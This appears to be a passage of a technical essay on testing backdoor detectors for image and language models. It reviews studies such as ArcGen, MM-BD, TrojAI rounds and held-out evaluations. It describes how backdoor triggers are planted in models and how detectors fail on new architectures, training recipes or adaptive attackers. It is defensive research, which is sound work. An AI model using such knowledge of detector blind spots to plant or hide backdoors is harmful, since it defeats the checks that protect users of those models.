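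The low score may not be due to unfamiliarity. MM-BD, a detector that needs no training models, scored 0.95 on SENet18 but also failed on these EfficientNets (0.49). Unfamiliarity can't explain that failure, because MM-BD isn't trained on any architecture, so the backdoors in these EfficientNets may simply be hard to find. Training a detector on EfficientNetB0 traffic-sign models would show how much better it does when the architecture is familiar. The study didn't test this, because it always held that architecture out for traffic signs.

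The study does allow this check for MobileNetV2, because some of its experiments include that architecture in training and others don't. MNTD scored 0.55 and 0.57 on MobileNetV2 when it was held out, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when it was included, so the low scores were clearly due mostly to unfamiliarity. An evaluator should report both scores for every held-out architecture, since a low held-out score alone could reflect either unfamiliarity or an architecture that is difficult even when included in training.

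Yang and colleagues also tested a larger change in architecture, from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with a different kind of layer. The models sorted larger photographs into ten classes. After training on ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, ArcGen had AUCs of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.88 on three transformers with patch triggers. When the detector's training models had also learned a different set of ten classes, these AUCs fell to 0.73, 0.73 and 0.81, while MNTD scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

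The transformers had a new architecture and, because they started from pre-trained weights, perhaps a new training recipe too. ArcGen still did better on them than on the traffic-sign EfficientNets, which are convolutional networks like the ones in its training set. How different two architectures look to an engineer is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector will transfer between them.

### One held-out split is not enough

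A different choice of training architectures could have made ArcGen look much better or much worse. Yang and colleagues repeated the traffic-sign experiment with eight choices and never trained on ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0:

| Training architectures | ArcGen on ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen on EfficientNetB0 | MNTD on EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, SENet18 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Simple, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
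| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Simple, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Simple, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Simple, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Simple, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

For ArcGen on EfficientNetB0, the AUCs from the eight splits have a mean of 0.73 and a sample standard deviation of 0.13. They range from 0.49, about chance, to 0.90, which is good, even though the method, task and held-out architecture are the same throughout. Reporting only one split could therefore have made ArcGen look anywhere from useless to good on EfficientNetB0.

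Part of the pattern probably arises because EfficientNet's main building block was developed from the one in MobileNetV2. In the six splits that include MobileNetV2, the training set therefore contains a close relative of EfficientNetB0. ArcGen averaged 0.79 on EfficientNetB0 in those splits and 0.55 when MobileNetV2 was not in the training set. To support a claim about unrelated architectures, an evaluator should hold the two out together.

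More training architectures did not always help. Adding the simple network to MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18 lowered ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.90 to 0.73, and MNTD's from 0.68 to 0.56. Adding it to ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 lowered ArcGen's AUC from 0.83 to 0.76. In the Windows malware experiments by Dambra and colleagues, by contrast, detection of new families improved as the training set covered more families. A shallow network may have so little in common with deeper ones that aligning it with them discards useful information, but Yang and colleagues leave the cause to future work. They also average five runs without reporting the spread, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

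### Leaving out one family at a time

With six architectures there are 20 ways to choose three for training, and the eight splits above include only four of them. Leave-one-family-out testing is a more systematic alternative, in which every family takes one turn as the new one:

1. Sort the architectures into families, with close relatives such as ResNet18 and ResNet50 in the same family.
2. Set one family aside, including its clean models.
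3. Train the detector on the other families, and use only those to tune it and set its threshold.
4. Score the detector on the family set aside.
5. Repeat until every family has had its turn, and report each score along with the mean and the lowest.

If the developer tunes the detector in the third step on a random sample of the training families' models, the chosen settings will be the ones that suit familiar architectures. It is better to hold out a second family during tuning, choose the settings that work best on it, and then retrain on all the training families.

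The extra splits add little computing time, because the evaluator trains the models only once. Yang and colleagues took about 15 minutes to train each model and had eight graphics cards. At that rate, with all eight cards running in parallel, training 512 models in each of six architectures would take about 96 hours. Training ArcGen took about three and a half hours, so six rounds of detector training would add about 21 hours.

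Xu and colleagues ran a test like this on MNTD in 2019, with six architectures and models that tell cats from dogs. Each time, they trained the detector on 64 models of each of the other five architectures:

| Held-out architecture | Close relative in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 0.84 |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-169 | 0.90 |
| DenseNet-169 | DenseNet-121 | 0.82 |
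| MobileNetV2 | None | 0.88 |
| GoogLeNet | None | 0.86 |

These scores are far above the 0.52 to 0.57 that the same method later got on traffic signs. This test left out one architecture at a time, not a whole family, so all but two of the held-out architectures had close relatives in training. Those relatives don't clearly explain the higher scores, because MNTD did at least as well on the two architectures without them. With only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models per architecture, an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of about 0.14 either way, so chance alone could produce all the differences in the table.

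MNTD may have done better in that experiment for other reasons. The experiment used five training architectures instead of three, its models had two classes instead of 43, and the test models' triggers came from the same random procedure as the training triggers. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters.

Researchers can build a larger test from published models. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, which describes TrojAI's Round 2, lists more than 20 architectures, including five ResNets, two Wide ResNets, four DenseNets and three ShuffleNets. NIST recorded the architecture of each of the 1,104 training models, so researchers can group them by family. If the architectures are evenly represented, holding out the ResNets and Wide ResNets would give a test set of more than 300 models. However, NIST did not control the mix, and some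 architectures may have few backdoored examples.

MNTD and ArcGen could not run on the Round 2 models without changes, because both need a fixed-length list of model outputs and these models have between 5 and 25 classes. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of ArcGen, which must be retrained whenever the number of classes changes. A detector can therefore work fairly well on new architectures and still produce no result for most of the models a buyer might receive.

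### Repeating a test is different from holding out

Recent work on language models often covers several model families without holding any of them out. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, 2026) uses three families, with separate calibration and test sets for each. Each calibration set has 100 backdoored adapters, and each test set has 50 more. The paper describes the use of three families as a test of "whether the proposed weight-space signature transfers across architectures", but good results on all three would mean only that a developer can refit the method for each family.

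Lelle's weight statistic did not carry over from one size of Qwen to another, and Lelle concludes that detection from weights needs separate calibration for every base model. A buyer who follows this advice must obtain or build labelled adapters for a new base model before examining any suspect ones.

### TrojAI detectors on models from other rounds

TrojAI's evaluators wanted to know whether teams were building detectors that worked only on the round they were submitted to. Reese and colleagues describe how the evaluators tested this with three image-classification rounds: Round 2 (August 2020), Round 3 (December 2020) and Round 4 (February 2021). They ran the detectors from each round on the models from all three. They couldn't include every TrojAI round, because a detector built for one task, such as classifying images, usually can't run on models built for another.

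The measure was cross-entropy. Many detectors did badly even on their own round, so the informative ones are those that did well there. Two teams, SRI's and a group from Purdue and Rutgers universities, had such detectors in all three rounds. The Purdue and Rutgers group was part of the larger team led by Peraton (then called Perspecta).

| Detectors built for | Purdue and Rutgers | SRI |
|---|---|---|
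| Round 2 | Good on Round 2, slight transfer to Round 3, poor on Round 4 | Good on Round 2, slight transfer to Rounds 3 and 4 |
| Round 3 | Good on Round 3, several also good on Round 2, none on Round 4 | Fairly good on Round 3, limited transfer to Rounds 2 and 4 |
| Round 4 | Good on Round 4, some also good on Round 2 and reasonable on Round 3 | Good on Round 4, poor on Rounds 2 and 3 |

A UC San Diego group on ARM's team did slightly better than SRI on Round 3, but its detectors transferred poorly to the other two rounds.

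The evaluators had expected detectors to become more general as teams saw more kinds of model. The Purdue and Rutgers detectors did, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme, but SRI's Round 4 detectors transferred no better than its earlier ones.

The improvement was also limited to older models. By the time teams built their Round 4 detectors, NIST had published labelled models from Rounds 2 and 3, which a team could use for training or at least for checking its work. A buyer cares about how well a detector works on later models, and the Purdue and Rutgers detectors showed no progress there. Those from Round 2 transferred slightly to Round 3, and none from Round 3 transferred well to Round 4.

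Cross-entropy makes the failures harder to interpret because it also penalises a detector that ranks another round's models fairly well but gives badly calibrated probabilities. Reporting AUC as well would have shown which detectors needed only new thresholds and which could no longer tell backdoored models from clean ones.

### Why a new round can't identify the cause

Rounds 2 and 3 come close to a controlled comparison. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) describes the round 3 models as "identical to round 2, with the addition of adversarial training", and NIST documents the same design. Both rounds used the same list of architectures and the same kinds of trigger, so new architectures are unlikely to explain the weak transfer between them. The change in training recipe is the more likely cause, and a test that held out only architectures would have missed it.

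Even this single change had several parts, since NIST used two methods of adversarial training, at three strengths, on both clean and backdoored models. Concerns about false positives were one reason for moving on from the Round 2 data, according to Kulp-McDowall. If clean Round 2 models were unusually easy to fool, a Round 3 detector might flag them because of their own flaws, and its poor score on Round 2 would be weak evidence of how well it finds backdoors.

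The failures on Round 4 are harder to explain. According to NIST, its models also had adversarial training, so the presence of that training alone can't explain why Round 3 detectors failed on them. Over the image rounds, the evaluators also introduced more selective triggers and models with more than one trigger. When several such changes are made at once, any of them could have caused a low score on the new round, as could a combination of changes that would each have been harmless alone.

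TrojAI had good reasons to build its rounds this way. It wanted each round to be harder than the last, and a buyer's next model may well be new in several respects. Testing on a held-out round gives a realistic warning that a detector will fail, and the evaluator can then look for the cause in other ways.

Scoring the clean models separately can help explain why a detector does worse on a new test round. Clean models contain no working backdoor, so if false alarms rise sharply, new kinds of backdoor can't be the direct cause, and the evaluator should look at the architectures and training recipes. If false alarms stay the same and only missed backdoors increase, the evaluator should mainly suspect new triggers, although a new recipe can also make backdoors harder to find.

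Another option is to build small bridging sets. Suppose a new round changes the architectures, the triggers and the training recipe. The evaluator makes three extra sets of models, each like the new round but with one of these changes reversed. If the old detector recovers only on the set with the old triggers, the triggers are the main obstacle. If it recovers on none of the sets, any two of the changes together are enough to defeat it. Further sets, each with only one of the changes, would show whether one alone is enough. Each set needs its own clean models, because changing the architecture or recipe affects them too.

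## Holding out attacks and training recipes

Two models with the same architecture can still look very different to a detector. One ResNet may respond to a sticker and another to a slight distortion of the whole image. Searching for a small patch suits only the first. Two ResNets may also have the same sticker trigger but have learned it to different degrees, so their weights differ.

An attack consists of a trigger, a planted behaviour and a method of inserting them. A training recipe is the set of choices about how to train the model, such as the number of epochs, the learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) and the share of poisoned examples. An evaluator can hold out either one while keeping the architectures the same.

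### Three attacks absent from training

Yang and colleagues also tested their detectors on three published attacks that were absent from training. SIG lays wavy stripes over the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and BppAttack reduces its range of colours. The SIG test used 256 backdoored models per architecture, and the other two used 64 each.

Each cell below gives two average AUCs, the first for two architectures in the training set (SENet18 and ResNet18) and the second for the three new ones. Averaging the two groups separately distinguishes the effect of a new attack from that of a new architecture. The patch rows come from the main experiment.

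| Attack | Images | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Handwritten digits | 0.82 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.81 |
| SIG | Handwritten digits | 0.95 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.96 → 0.89 |
| Patch | Traffic signs | 0.88 → 0.53 | 0.66 → 0.49 | 0.97 → 0.80 |
| WaNet | Traffic signs | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.47 | 0.98 → 0.81 |
| BppAttack | Traffic signs | 0.98 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.47 | 1.00 → 0.81 |

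On familiar architectures, the new attacks were easier to detect than ordinary patches, except for ULPs on SIG. A new architecture lowered the AUC in every row, by up to 0.43, so in this experiment it was a much bigger obstacle than a new attack.

That doesn't mean the detectors can handle every new attack, because SIG may not have been very new to them, even though it was held out of training. Their training triggers ranged from solid stickers to faint overlays, and SIG's stripes resemble a faint overlay.

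WaNet and BppAttack raise a different problem, because both change the training procedure as well as the trigger. Yang and colleagues compared these backdoored models with the clean models from their main experiment, which were trained normally. A detector could have scored well by picking up on the unusual training, even if it found no trace of a backdoor. Testing it against clean models trained with the same procedures would show whether it can detect the backdoor itself.

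Yang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows everything about the detector and adjusts the backdoored models to evade it. In the most damaging version, the AUC across all six architectures was 0.69 for ArcGen and 0.39 for MNTD, compared with 0.87 and 0.75 for ordinary patches on traffic signs. A good score on a held-out attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work against an attacker who has studied it.

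### Models trained more or less than the benchmark default

Benchmark builders tend to choose training recipes that produce a working backdoor quickly, but an attacker has no particular reason to use the same ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much detectors depend on these recipes.

They used two trigger-inversion methods for text, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier. The meta-classifier works from weight statistics, like the ICSI detector, and they trained it on models with default recipes. All three detectors did reasonably well on 140 models from TrojAI's Round 9:

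| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then built their own backdoored models from RoBERTa-base, a small language model. They used two datasets, one for judging film reviews and one for recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each dataset and trigger, they trained models at the default intensity, a higher one and a lower one, and confirmed that the backdoors worked.

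Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors give 18 settings. The more intensively trained models were harder to detect than the default models in 12 settings, and the less intensively trained models were also harder to detect in 12. In one setting on the hate-speech data, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

The count of 12 may understate the problem, because some scores were already too low to fall much. PICCOLO already missed nearly all the default models trained on film reviews, even though it had caught 81% of the backdoored models from TrojAI.

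Yan and colleagues investigated why the detectors failed. Trigger inversion searches for a trigger using a loss that should fall as a candidate trigger becomes more effective. In one group of models, the loss was about 5.0 even at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 in the default models, so a search that found the trigger would probably not have identified it. In another group, the loss gave the search almost no direction until it was very close to the trigger. The meta-classifier failed on models whose weight statistics were very different from those of its training models, much as MNTD failed on architectures whose outputs it had not been trained on.

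The main results are detection rates on backdoored models only, so a fall from 100% to 0% could mean that the meta-classifier no longer ranked backdoored models above clean ones, or that its threshold was in the wrong place. AUC would have helped to tell these apart. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only one small base model and only backdoors that cause misclassification. They suggest training meta-classifiers on a wider range of intensities but did not test this.

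### Tests since 2024

Several newer studies vary the attack or part of the recipe. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes DFBScanner, which looks for anomalies in an image model's weights. In one test, its developers set it up using a random half of the attacks for each combination of architecture and dataset, and it still caught most backdoored models with few false alarms. A random half may well include an attack similar to each one left out, so this test is easier than holding out a whole type of trigger.

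*HalluProbe* (2026) varies the share of poisoned examples for six attacks on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. The detection rate rose quickly as the backdoors began to work and then stayed high. This is encouraging, but the test changed only one part of the training recipe and counted only backdoored models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

Holding out a training recipe can leave an evaluator with no working backdoors to test on. The experiment in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) produced 72 poisoned language models and 24 matching clean ones, using two learning rates, two amounts of poisoned data and two random seeds. All 16 successful attacks used the same learning rate. If an evaluator had held out the other rate, none of the held-out models would have had an effective backdoor, and a detector that labelled them all clean would have been correct.

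*ToxScreen* (2026) offers a much larger set of models for such tests, with about 800 backdoored language models in six sizes. They vary in the attacker's goal, the type of trigger and the share of poisoned data. Some also get unusual scores on truthfulness tests or become easier to talk into breaking their safety rules, so a detector could pick up these side effects instead of the backdoor.

Other recent model populations vary the recipe only within one range. For example, Wang and colleagues drew the trigger's size, its placement, and the share of poisoned data from a predefined set of options.

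### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Some of the models that TrojAI's evaluators discarded had unreliable backdoors, which can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly or reach many users. If a trigger works 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute examined the discarded models from two rounds to see whether TrojAI's detectors could find these weaker backdoors.

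In the August 2023 round, the models answered questions about a text. Attack success was measured by F1 score, which had to exceed 0.75 for a model to qualify. Most of the discarded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector that teams submitted up to March 2024 on the discarded models and on the clean models from the original test. Most detectors did slightly worse than in the original test, but the median loss in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores did not consistently lose more than the others.

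The April 2024 round, which used large language models, gave a less reassuring result. The best detector from each of four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the four detectors' AUCs varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

This second test was very small. With 12 backdoored models and, for example, six clean ones, an AUC of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.29. A fall from 1.0 to near 0.5 is too large to be luck, but the differences between the weaker detectors could be luck. The original test had only 12 models in total, so its perfect scores were not very informative either.

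The two rounds also define weak backdoors differently. A language model counted as weak if none of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, so some of these backdoors may have been fairly reliable. The discarded models probably also differed from the others in their training, which could partly explain the fall in AUC.

Lelle tested six LoRA adapters trained on increasing amounts of poisoned data. The detector tries 21 phrases on each adapter and records how often the most effective one produces the planted behaviour. Its scores were 0.02, 0.02, 0.28, 0.53, 1.00 and 1.00. The first adapter was clean. The second was trained on a few poisoned examples but had no working backdoor, so its low score was correct. The third and fourth had partly learned the backdoor, and whether the detector flags them depends on its threshold. The scores are probably higher than a buyer would get, because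 the 21 phrases included the real trigger.

### One choice that split the results in two

A single decision by the evaluator can affect a result more than the whole training recipe. The Software Engineering Institute team found an example while studying linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.

These probes classify individual inputs rather than whole models. For each backdoor, the researchers gave the model some texts with the trigger and some without it, and recorded its internal activity after every layer. They averaged the activity separately for texts that did and did not activate the backdoor, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new texts. The method requires knowing the trigger, so a buyer could not use it to screen an unknown model.

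The team tested 40 of the 209 models trained for the April 2024 round. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the mean AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Layer-by-layer plots showed two groups of results, with mean AUCs of 0.998 and 0.865. The groups differed in where the evaluators had placed the planted response in the poisoned training texts.

The learning rate, the number of epochs and the share of poisoned data barely correlated with the AUC. This does not contradict the results from Yan and colleagues, because these probes had labelled examples of each backdoor they were tested on.

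Attack success correlated with the AUC at 0.82 overall, but at only 0.48 and −0.20 within the two groups. Most of the overall correlation arose because where the response was placed affected both attack success and detection. An evaluator who recorded attack success but not placement would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what makes a backdoor detectable.

### How TrojAI ranked the factors

A round of TrojAI could have more than 100 recorded settings per model, too many to compare by eye. The evaluators tried several kinds of plot and a method based on correlations, whose findings they could not reproduce. They settled on a procedure that treats each detector as a sealed box:

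1. They selected detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, relaxing these limits in a few rounds where too few detectors qualified.
2. They removed settings that never varied or that duplicated others.
3. For each detector, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's settings, to predict whether the detector would judge that model correctly.
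4. They used Shapley values to measure how much each setting contributed to the tree's predictions.

A Shapley value is a setting's average contribution over every order in which the settings could be revealed. Suppose a tree predicts that a detector is right 80% of the time. For one model, revealing only the recipe lowers the prediction to 70%, revealing only the architecture raises it to 82%, and revealing both lowers it to 68%. If the recipe is revealed first, it contributes −10 points and the architecture −2. If the architecture is revealed first, it contributes +2 and the recipe −14. The averages are −12 for the recipe and 0 for the architecture. The evaluators ignored the signs, averaged the values over all the models, and treated a shift of 2 points or less as no sensitivity.

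The table compares the effects of architecture and length of training in six rounds, in percentage points of detection accuracy:

| Round | Task of the models | Architecture | Number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Classifying traffic signs | 0.5 | 4.7 and 4.1 (two teams) |
| 6 | Judging reviews | 2 or less | 9.3 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 4.9 (whether the model used BERT) | 2 or less |
| 9 | Several text tasks | 2 or less | 4.3 |
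| 10 | Finding objects in images | 2 or less | 14.3 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 2 or less | 7.2 |

The evaluators concluded that detectors are often insensitive to well-known architectures, but that training choices such as the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate significantly affect accuracy. More epochs went with lower accuracy in Rounds 6, 10 and 13 but higher accuracy in Rounds 4 and 9. Yan and colleagues also found that departing from the default in either direction could cause problems.

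The ranking can hide serious failures on uncommon settings. In Round 9, one type of trigger phrase had an average effect of only 5.5 points because few models contained it. But detectors were right 32% of the time on models that did, compared with 86% on the rest. The evaluators give a margin of error of 4.5 points for the 32%, but they treat the 414 verdicts behind it as independent. Those verdicts came from 25 detectors judging about 17 models, so the true margin is wider.

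Averages over teams also hide differences. Sixteen detectors from one group in Round 11 were right on 95% of ResNet-50 models but only 67% of MobileNetV2 models.

The trees may be less reliable than they seem. In most rounds their F1 for imitating the detectors was 95% or higher, which gave the evaluators confidence in them. But if a detector is right on 85% of models, a tree that always predicts "right" already has an F1 of about 92%. The evaluators also did not limit the trees' size and apparently scored them on data that included their training examples, so the trees may have partly memorised the answers.

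A separate analysis by Johns Hopkins APL used software that searches recorded data for possible causes. It linked adversarial training to the performance of the best detectors in Rounds 4 and 6. The trees for Round 6, however, showed no sensitivity to the adversarial training method. The two analyses used different detectors and models, so both could be right. Their findings are best treated as hypotheses to test in a controlled experiment.

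### Why these detectors can still fail on a new architecture

The finding that architecture hardly matters is compatible with the poor results on held-out architectures, because the two come from different experiments. In a TrojAI round, the training models had the same architectures as the test models, so a team could adjust its detector to each architecture. The sensitivity analysis measures whether the detector then did equally well on all of them. Holding out an architecture removes the examples a team needs to make that adjustment.

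In one ArcGen experiment, Yang and colleagues trained MNTD on four architectures and tested it on those four and two others. Its AUCs on the four it was trained on were 0.98, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.87, which differ from their mean by only 0.04 on average. On the two missing from its training, its AUCs were 0.75 and 0.56. Someone who tested only the first four could reasonably conclude that MNTD was robust to architecture.

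The analysis also left out detectors with an AUC below 0.85, which favoured the reassuring answer. A detector that failed on one of a round's three architectures would usually have fallen below that cutoff.

TrojAI's teams also had examples of the recipes to train on, but recipes still affected accuracy. Detectors may do even worse on recipes outside the range they were trained on, as the meta-classifier did in the study by Yan and colleagues. "Robust to architecture but sensitive to training" therefore describes performance on familiar models and does not justify holding out recipes instead of architectures.

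### Choosing what to hold out

It is better to group attacks by what the trigger does to the input than by the paper that introduced them. An evaluator who holds out SIG should also hold out other attacks that add a faint pattern across the whole image. For text, an evaluator might hold out all triggers based on sentence structure and train on triggers that are words or phrases.

The training recipes a test should cover depend on who could have planted the backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an outsider who can slip a little poisoned data into someone else's training set from a malicious developer who controls all of the training. An outsider cannot choose the recipe, so the test should cover the range of recipes that honest developers use, with small amounts of poison. The test needs a much wider range if the developer could be malicious, as when a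 buyer downloads models from strangers, because that developer can choose any recipe.

Recipes differ by degree, unlike architectures, and a random selection of held-out recipes will mostly fall between ones the detector has already seen. A more demanding test takes these steps:

1. Train clean and backdoored models with every recipe, so that the recipe does not reveal the label.
2. Sort the recipes by their effect on the models, such as how far the weights moved from the base model. The same setting can have a strong effect on one architecture and a weak one on another.
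3. Divide the recipes into bands and hold out the bands at both ends.
4. Check that the backdoors in the held-out bands work, and report the unreliable ones separately by attack success rate.
5. Train a second detector of the same kind with examples from every band, and compare the two.

Suppose there are five bands, each with 40 backdoored and 40 clean models, and the evaluator reserves half of each kind in every band for testing. The first detector trains on the other half of the middle three bands, which gives it 60 models of each kind. The second also trains on 60 of each kind, with 12 of each from every band.

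The first detector might have an AUC of 0.93 on the reserved models from the middle bands but only 0.62 on those from the outer bands. If the second detector scores 0.85 on the same outer models, the first did poorly there mostly because it lacked examples, and more varied training models would help. If the second also scores about 0.62, backdoors made with the outer recipes are hard for this type of detector to find even with examples, and the developer probably needs a different method.

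## Testing large language models and detectors that need no training

Holding out families obviously makes sense for a detector that learns from example models. Other detectors use no example models and apply a fixed rule to the suspect model, so a developer might argue that they cannot overfit and that any convenient test set will do.

The argument has some merit, because a rule of this kind usually compares parts of the suspect model with each other. If a new architecture raises every part's score by the same amount, the comparison still works. But the results of MM-BD, a well-known detector of this type, show that a fixed rule can also fail on unfamiliar architectures.

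### A rule based on output margins

An image classifier computes a logit for each class. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look for a class whose margin can go unusually high:

1. For each class, start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise that class's margin as far as possible. Do this from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin.
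2. Set aside the class with the largest margin of all, and fit a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the margins of the others.
3. Compute *p* = 1 − *H*(*r*)ᴷ⁻¹, where *r* is the largest margin, *H*(*r*) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below it, and *K* is the number of classes.
4. Flag the model if *p* is below 0.05.

The exponent is there because the largest of many ordinary margins will look large by chance. With ten classes, a top margin at the 99th percentile gives *p* = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09, and the model passes. At the 99.9th percentile, *p* is about 0.01 and MM-BD flags the model.

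A simplified linear classifier shows why a backdoor should enlarge the margin. Suppose the trained classifier assigns every example, clean or poisoned, its training label with a margin of at least τ. A clean image from class *s* then scores at least τ higher for *s* than for the attacker's target class *t*. With the trigger added, the same image scores at least τ higher for *t* than for *s*. The trigger must therefore raise the score for *t* relative to *s* by at least 2τ. Real networks are not linear, but their triggers also have to override everything else in the picture.

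The rule worked well in its developers' own tests. With the threshold fixed at 0.05, it flagged seven of 100 clean models, close to the 5% that the threshold implies. It also detected at least 73% of the backdoored models in every group, across several kinds of trigger. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored models with a privacy technique that adds noise. The margins of all classes shrank, but MM-BD still detected all five models, as expected of a rule that compares classes within one model.

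However, the main tests used only one architecture for each of the four image datasets: ResNet-18, VGG-16, ResNet-34 or MobileNet. All four are convolutional networks.

### The same rule on eight architectures

Yang and colleagues ran MM-BD on a wider range of models, with a patch as the trigger. These are the AUCs they report:

| Architecture | Traffic signs | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs | ImageNet photographs |
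|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | – | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/32 | – | – | – | 0.53 |
| ViT-L/32 | – | – | – | 0.47 |

MM-BD did no better than chance on any of the vision transformers (the last three rows). On the small colour photographs, it scored 0.94 with ResNet18 and 0.45 with EfficientNetB0, so a buyer who knew only the ResNet18 score would have badly overestimated how well it worked with EfficientNetB0. Its developers had used ResNet18 and these photographs for most of their experiments.

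ArcGen, which was trained only on convolutional networks, scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on the same three transformer architectures, so their backdoors were detectable. In this case the trained detector worked better on a new kind of model than the one that needs no training.

The figures may reflect MM-BD's threshold more than its ability to rank models. Every value in the first three columns is, to within rounding, a multiple of 1/512. Yes-or-no verdicts on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models would produce this pattern, but AUCs computed from continuous scores almost never would. Each figure is probably the average of two rates, the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of clean models passed. If so, a value near 0.5 means MM-BD's verdicts were no better than flagging every model, or none. Its *p*-values might still have ranked the models somewhat better. Evaluators can avoid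 this doubt by saving the continuous scores and computing the AUC from them.

It is also uncertain whether MM-BD fails on transformers because of their architecture or their training recipe, since they are the only models tested that are known to have started from pre-trained weights. Running MM-BD on convolutional networks fine-tuned from pre-trained weights would help separate the two effects.

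### What takes the place of training data

A detector without a training set still depends on the models its developers had in mind. Their choices affect the detector in at least three ways.

MM-BD relies on the assumption that a backdoor has one target class and a trigger that nearly always works. Wang and colleagues tested it on an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, using different amounts of poison. When the attack success rate was 94%, MM-BD detected the backdoor in all ten models. At 65% it detected six, and at 11% only one. They also warn that a badly unbalanced training set can inflate a class's margin, which could cause a false alarm on a clean model.

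A detection threshold of 0.05 gives 5% false alarms only if the margins of clean models follow the assumed distribution. MM-BD assumes a Gamma distribution, which it fits to just nine numbers for a ten-class model. Tests on ResNets can't show whether that distribution suits the margins of transformers.

Wang and colleagues say that two search settings, the number of random starts and the stopping rule, are not critical to accuracy. That may be true of the networks they used, but if the search gets stuck more often on another architecture, it will underestimate the margins, and the target class may no longer stand out.

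*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is a more explicit example. It assumes a buyer who has one model, a few clean inputs and no access to the weights. The detector searches for a working trigger within a set of templates, such as patches, overlays, colour filters and warps. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels. It keeps any change that makes the trigger more effective. Early in the search, it often also keeps changes that make the trigger less effective, so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre one.

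Popovic and colleagues call this approach deduction from a description of the attack, as opposed to induction from examples. Someone still has to write the description, and the list of templates plays much the same role as the list of attacks in a training set. A fair held-out attack for this detector is therefore one that none of its templates can imitate, and a new patch design would be a much easier test.

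Testing such a detector on new families takes a little more record-keeping than testing a trained one:

1. Ask the developers for every architecture, task and attack on which they tried the detector while designing it, including the attempts that failed.
2. Freeze the code, the threshold and the search settings.
3. Run the detector on a family from the list and on families absent from it.
4. Report the AUC and the error rates at the frozen threshold separately for each family.

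Published results are a poor substitute for the list in the first step, because a developer may have tried a rule on six architectures, adjusted it until it worked on four, and published results for only those four.

### TrojAI's language-model rounds

MM-BD is hard to apply to language models. Its search makes tiny adjustments to pixels, and text has no equivalent. Wang and colleagues caution that the method may work poorly there and suggest other kinds of search. A language model also has no short list of classes to compare, because it selects each token (a word or piece of a word) from tens of thousands.

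Test populations are also much smaller. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's April 2024 round had 12 training models and 12 test models, that the October 2024 round had 11 and 136, and that neither round had a holdout set.

The test sets contain few language models mainly because each model is so large. The 1,200 image classifiers in TrojAI's first round took up 123 gigabytes, while the 24 language models in the April 2024 round took up 305. The evaluators trained 209 models for that round but published only those 24. To be included, a backdoored model needed reliable triggers and a score above 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

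The April models are all fine-tuned from one base model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The round could therefore show that a detector works on new fine-tuned versions of that model, but not that it works on versions of other base models.

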